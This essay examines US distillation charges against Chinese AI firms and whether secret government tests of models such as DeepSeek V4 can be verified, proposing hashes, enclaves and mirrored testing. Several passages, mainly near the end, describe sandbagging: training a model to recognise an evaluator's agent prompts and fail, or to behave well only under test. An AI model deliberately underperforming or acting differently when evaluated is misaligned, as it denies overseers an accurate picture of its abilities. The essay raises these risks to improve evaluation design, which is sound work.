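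This summary is detailed, but it contains no evidence that an outsider can check. The charges against each company come without request logs, account names or network addresses. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the warning signs that the agencies gave to American companies. These are general patterns, such as accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage immediately. They could help a company spot copying, but they don't connect any particular account to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

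There is even less evidence for the claim about the Chinese government. The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld calls an inference without direct evidence of state direction.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations "groundless and without legal basis" the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence".

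The two defences in the ministry's reply are hard to reconcile, because "groundless" suggests that the companies didn't do it and "common practice" suggests that they did and that it was acceptable. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry answered none of the charges against particular companies, and that no company was known to have published a rebuttal.

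The agencies say DeepSeek copied from the 12 models listed for it between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of those models came out later: GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. They also say the copied data helped train DeepSeek's R1, which by their own account appeared in early 2025, partway through that period. Loose dating and later versions of R1 may explain these discrepancies. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any controls to copy from it.

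These mistakes show that an accused company can test a summary without seeing the underlying evidence, and that the agencies could have checked their summary more carefully. The main charge could still be true.

Anthropic has made a similar accusation, saying that it had disrupted further copying by seven Chinese laboratories since its first report in February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to act against them. The three agencies put their names to one document, so they do not count as three separate confirmations. They may also have relied on American companies' logs, in which case their evidence would partly be the same as Anthropic's.

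The US has a plausible reason for withholding the details, since publishing the accounts it identified could let the companies work out how it found them. The agencies also advise American developers to give suspected copiers weaker replies without telling them, which works only while the suspects don't know. A Chinese government laboratory that tested an American model through unannounced accounts might therefore look like a copier, receive weaker replies and underestimate what the model can do.

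The US could still show more than it has. DeepSeek presumably knows what it asked American models, so a sample of its own requests would reveal little except which accounts the US had noticed. A neutral expert could read the sample and check the payment records that link the accounts to the company. The US would lose some ability to detect those accounts, but it could choose accounts it had already blocked.

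The accused companies would struggle to clear themselves, because even if they opened their training data, nobody could be sure they had shown all of it. A model that sometimes writes like Claude isn't conclusive evidence either, since people have posted so many of Claude's replies online that a developer could collect them by accident.

George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings of their AI dialogue. American officials could show more evidence in a closed meeting than in a public document, but they would have to assume that the companies would soon hear about it.

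## Whether results from a secret test can be accepted

When a government tests a rival's model with hidden questions, the rival can't check the result. Chinese researchers can run DeepSeek V4 themselves, since anyone can download it, but they need the questions to check the American score. The Chinese companies accused of distillation are in a similar position because they can't see the evidence against them.

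### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with its weights in late April 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it the same month. CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI ran the weights on Nvidia chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that it had installed the model properly, it repeated GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score. That check would miss some faults, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice. A model could do well on it and still struggle on the three of CAISI's nine benchmarks that required tools, if those tools were badly configured.

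CAISI combined the scores by applying the Rasch formula to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. On the resulting scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore more than 12 times V4's.

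The eight-month figure is based on V4's similarity to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. DeepSeek's published scores made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report made a more modest claim, that V4 was "3 to 6 months behind" the best models, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It cites no dated record of that commitment, so outsiders can't verify this.

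### Where the gaps are

The table shows V4's score on each benchmark and by how many percentage points it trailed the two American models. A minus sign means V4 was ahead.

| Benchmark | Items | V4's score | Behind GPT-5.5 | Behind Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 44% | 34 | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 33 | 17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 39 | 14 |
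| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 7 | 5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 5 | −2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 3 | −5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 0 | −1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 3 | −2 |

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of about 34 points on the two held-out benchmarks, compared with about 9 on the seven public ones. It trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of about 17 points on the held-out benchmarks and about 1 on the public ones.

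The pattern could mean that DeepSeek trained V4 toward the public tests, that V4 is worse at long or unfamiliar tasks, or both. The first explanation is less certain because the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose hacking puzzles come from a public website, and because V4 had little room to fall behind in mathematics, where it scored at least 96% on every test. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

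Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the seven public tests, but not the two held-out ones. Averaging V4's deficit within each subject area and then across the areas, as CAISI weights its own fit, gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap depends on the held-out tests. On all nine tests, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 20 points and Opus 4.6 by about 8. Without the held-out tests, the deficits are about 13 and 4. Outsiders could therefore confirm perhaps half to two-thirds of the difference. These proportions are approximate because CAISI's rating isn't an average of percentages.

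The held-out tests also weren't equally secret from every company. CAISI explains in its GLM-5.2 assessment that it downloads Chinese models but reaches American ones through cloud APIs. PortBench is therefore private from DeepSeek but may be only semi-private from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same is true of ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize tests American models through their owners' APIs. CAISI calls both sets uncontaminated, and there is no evidence that an American company trained on either. But a Chinese critic could fairly say that any leak would have favoured the American side.

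### The critics, and Beijing's replies

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, ollin, read the results as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that the American government was reporting wins for American models on tests nobody else can run. That reading fits PortBench well enough, but not ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a nonprofit, or the hacking benchmark, which ollin wrongly took to be private. Ollin's other point applies to any test. A tester can bias the result without inventing anything, by looking harder for bugs when its own side's models do badly.

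The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, with a private company's index, which shows a fairly steady one. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because CAISI writes only that the US tends to lead by about eight months, and that could be a steady gap in time even if the scores move apart.

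American officials have encouraged the suspicion of bias. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and described the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI was more careful, calling the results preliminary and saying its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A Chinese official who read only the press release would have had little reason to trust the next test.

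Beijing doesn't seem to have answered the V4 evaluation directly. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows* reports that when a reporter asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about US government tests of Chinese models for ideological bias, its spokesman didn't address the memo that described them. China's Commerce Ministry did reject an American claim that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from US models, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, but it was responding to an accusation of copying rather than to an evaluation.

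The closest source to a Chinese view of such assessments is an editor's note on the website Huxiu (2026), which introduces a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report calls for the US to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. According to the note, claims of a Chinese threat ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. The 72-hour deadline would make this suspicion harder to dispel, because nobody outside the government would have time to review the test before the assessment was published.

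### What had changed by July

CAISI disclosed more about its methods when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July. It matched two of the scores published by the developer, Z.ai, instead of one, and gave a margin of error for nearly every result. It also said that it had used a Z.ai prompt for the mathematics tests, and that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. This helps readers judge how much a score depends on the tester's choices.

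The secret part of the test was no easier to check. ARC-AGI-2 was no longer in the table, so PortBench was the only non-public test of capability. CAISI had promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but the July assessment adds only that the score is based on how many hidden checks the rewritten program passes. The assessment doesn't repeat the statement about choosing benchmarks in advance. Two other test sets, which measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests about hacking and biology, are also private.

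### Correct, checkable and accepted

People who argue about secret test results often want different things from them. Some want the score to accurately reflect what the model can do, some want outsiders to be able to check the result, and some want the tested state to accept it, at least enough to act on it.

A result can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. Anyone can check V4's public scores, but they may overstate its ability. PortBench may measure V4's programming ability more accurately, but only CAISI can confirm the score. A government might also accept a wrong result that suited it.

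Secrecy helps make results correct because a developer can't train on questions it hasn't seen. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which recently built a test of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, said that holding out the data means people can "trust the results", according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) That is a good argument for a customer who already trusts Scale, but a sceptic who can't see the questions can't spot a wrong answer key or a task that suits one country's software. Secrecy can also make a result less correct, because some of these mistakes then remain in the test, as they did for 19 months in FrontierMath.

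Whether the tested state accepts a result depends heavily on the consequences. DeepSeek had already conceded a lag of three to six months, so China would lose little by accepting a finding of eight months. It would lose far more by accepting a finding that one of its models could help someone make a pathogen, if the company then had to withdraw the model.

The tested state will also ask what it would gain from a good result. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in its November report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and the report has a classified annex. The worry is reasonable, since a developer can train a model to behave well during tests. But if American politicians can dismiss any good result on these grounds, a Chinese developer has little reason to cooperate.

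### Publishing the method and hiding the key

Cryptographers faced a similar choice between secrecy and scrutiny. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. An army can change a key in minutes but needs years to replace a cipher system. Publishing the system also lets friendly experts find its flaws.

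If Kerckhoffs's principle were applied to AI tests, the testing state would publish its harness, its statistical methods and its rules for writing questions. Only the questions themselves, which correspond to the key, would stay secret. CAISI already publishes some of this information, including the name of the program that runs its tool-using tests, the limit on how much text a model may process per task and the formula behind its ratings.

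The analogy has a weakness, because a cipher's key is random and test items are not. Knowing exactly how a good cipher works doesn't help anyone guess the key. But someone who knows that PortBench asks a model to rewrite command-line tools in another language can download thousands of such tools and train the model on them. This wouldn't be cheating, and the model would get better at that task, but its score would no longer be a good measure of its general programming ability.

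There is little sign so far that this has happened. CAISI described PortBench publicly on 1 May, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, slightly below V4's 43.8%. But six weeks is a short time to prepare, and Z.ai may not have cared about an American government test. A sudden rise on PortBench over the next year, without a similar rise on tests that CAISI hadn't described, would be better evidence.

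A published method is more useful to a state that wants a low score. CAISI runs its tool-using tests with a standard agent from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, so anyone can read the instructions the agent gives to a model. A developer could train a model to recognise these instructions and fail, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test. This would work even if the tester ran the model from downloaded weights.

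The testers could treat the wording of the instructions, the names of the tools and the order of the tasks as part of the key. They would publish the rules for generating these details, then generate new details at random for each test. Wording alone can change a score, as GLM-5.2's mathematics results show, so they would have to try several versions on each model.

Other parts of a method may be too sensitive to publish, such as a pass mark that reveals what American cyber operators can do. Bucknall and colleagues suggest matching openness to sensitivity, with private tests for subjects that touch national security and more transparency elsewhere. On that basis, CAISI could disclose much more about PortBench than about its biology questions.

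### Releasing questions after use

If CAISI retired some PortBench tasks and published them, Chinese researchers could run V4 on them and see whether they got the same scores. They could do this years later, because the weights that DeepSeek published won't change. Results for a closed model are harder to check, since its owner may have withdrawn the version the testers used.

The release would come too late to help V4, but it would show DeepSeek the questions' style, difficulty and mix of subjects. Revealing this seems acceptable for tasks about rewriting software, but not for questions about pathogens.

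If the testing state chooses which questions to release, it can publish its best ones and keep the faulty ones hidden. The two states could instead choose by lottery, as they might for inspection sites. Suppose a test has 400 questions, 40 of them faulty, and the lottery releases 40. The chance that at least one faulty question is released is about 99%. The tested state would find about four on average, which would give it a reasonable estimate of the error rate in the 360 questions it hasn't seen.

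### Fixing the test in advance

Releasing items later is more convincing if the testers published a hash before the test. The hashed file should contain a long random number and everything that might affect the result, including the items, the answer key, the scorer, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The random number matters most when the testers hash the pass mark separately, because a rival could otherwise hash all 101 whole percentages and see which matches.

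With a single hash for the whole file, the testers would have to reveal everything to prove anything. A structure called a Merkle tree avoids this:

1. The testers hash each item together with its own random number.
2. They join the resulting hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. They repeat this until one hash is left, and publish it.

To prove later that an item was in the test, the testers reveal the item, its random number and a few of the other hashes, at most nine for a test of 400 items. The other 399 items stay secret. Before then, the tested state learns almost nothing except that somebody has prepared a test.

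The hash proves that the test hasn't changed since a certain date, but the testers may have chosen it unfairly before then. Suppose they write 20 sets of 100 questions, try them all on the rival's model and commit to the set on which it does worst. If the model gets about half the questions right, luck alone would make its score on that set about nine points too low.

When a model's weights are published, testers could easily choose tests to suit the result, because they can run the model in private as often as they like. The hash therefore has to be published before the model is. If CAISI had published a hash of its benchmark list and PortBench tasks the day before V4 became available on 23 April, nobody could accuse it of choosing them to suit the result. Testers would also need a public register with one numbered entry per test, so that they couldn't publish 20 hashes and reveal the contents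 behind only the convenient one.

### Reviewers whom both sides approve

A hash can't show that the questions are good, so somebody has to read them. Bucknall and colleagues think the EU's AI Act contains an early form of the accreditation they propose, since it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

Accreditation of that kind covers an evaluator's general competence, but China would want to know whether a particular test was fair. Reviewers could check whether the items match the declared subject, whether the answer key is correct, and whether both countries' models got the same tools and the same number of attempts. They would publish only their conclusions on these points, so the tested state would learn little about the items.

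Every reviewer would still be another person who could leak the test. A Chinese reviewer would convince the Chinese government most, but after that reviewer had read the test items, the US government would have to assume that the Chinese government had them too. Reviewers from a third country would reduce this risk but not remove it. If they worked like the special advocates in British courts, they also could not discuss what they had read with the side they were protecting.

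Outsiders might be able to repeat a test without reading it. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit that ran the first enclave trial, according to NIST. If CAISI put PortBench into an enclave, foreign researchers could load V4 and see whether it scored 44%. This would expose an invented score or a careless installation of the model, but not a wrong answer key, because the enclave would use the same key.

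### Testing together

National AI institutes have run joint tests, though not between rivals. In the third exercise of an international network, institutes and officials from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They used public benchmarks and identified the models by letter instead of by name. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants mainly wanted to learn about testing methods, not to judge the models. Neither the US nor China appears among them.

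The exercise revealed faults that would matter in a dispute. In the cyber tests, the models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A developer could blame those failures on the test, although the models could still have solved some of the tasks another way. In the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human judges about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because the AI judges were more lenient.

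A rival would be good at finding such faults because it has a strong motive to look for them. But it can do so only if it can read the test records, which contain the test items. Public benchmarks avoid this problem, but the model may have trained on them.

Allies can share more, and in July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They may have been keeping their most sensitive items off machines they didn't control, though they don't say so. K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single public benchmark, ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than other models'.

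They also ran K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Two institutes are less likely than one to overlook a bug, but Beijing would hardly regard the UK as neutral.

Public test items at least let outsiders investigate when scores don't match. CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives it 24% and doesn't explain the difference. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can look into that discrepancy, but only CAISI could look into a similar one on PortBench.

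The US and China could also write test items together. Both would then know the contents and could agree that the test was fair. But each would also have seen the questions its own model would face, so the test would be worthless for a state that trained its model to pass it. It would be safer for them to write the rules together, including the subjects, format and scoring, and then write their items separately.

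### Each state testing both models

Suppose each state writes 200 items under the agreed rules and tests both countries' models on them. The scores might look like this:

| | American items | Chinese items |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 70% | 60% |
| Chinese model | 50% | 56% |

The American model leads by 20 points on the American items and by 4 on the Chinese ones. If each state published only the result from its own test, the two results would seem to contradict each other. Together, they show that the American model is ahead on both sets of items and that each model does relatively better on its own country's items.

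Let g be the real gap between the models, u the advantage that the American model has on American items, and c the advantage that the Chinese model has on Chinese items. The gap on the American items is then g + u, and the gap on the Chinese items is g − c. Their average is

g + (u − c)/2

If the two home advantages are equal, they cancel, and the average of 12 points is a fair estimate of the real gap, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the American model's home advantage is 12 points and the Chinese model's is 4, the estimate is 4 points too high. The two states needn't agree on why the home advantage exists. It could come from training on the items, from language, or from testers who looked harder for bugs when their own side did badly.

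On a test of dangerous abilities, each state might train its model to fail its own items. That would make u and c negative, but they would still cancel if they were equal. Neither this comparison nor the comparison of exposed and fresh items would detect a model trained to fail at the whole subject.

The commenter ollin would not be surprised if Chinese testers reached the opposite conclusion to CAISI's. A mirrored test would check that prediction and show how much of each conclusion depended on who ran the test.

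Neither state would have to show the other its test items in advance. But because most leading American models are closed, China would have to run its items through an API or in an enclave. Until both sides can run their tests in private, the arrangement disadvantages China more than the US.

If the two gaps differed by more than chance could explain, the states could reveal the items on which their scorers or testers got the most surprising results. This would use up questions, but fewer than a random sample large enough to find the same faults.
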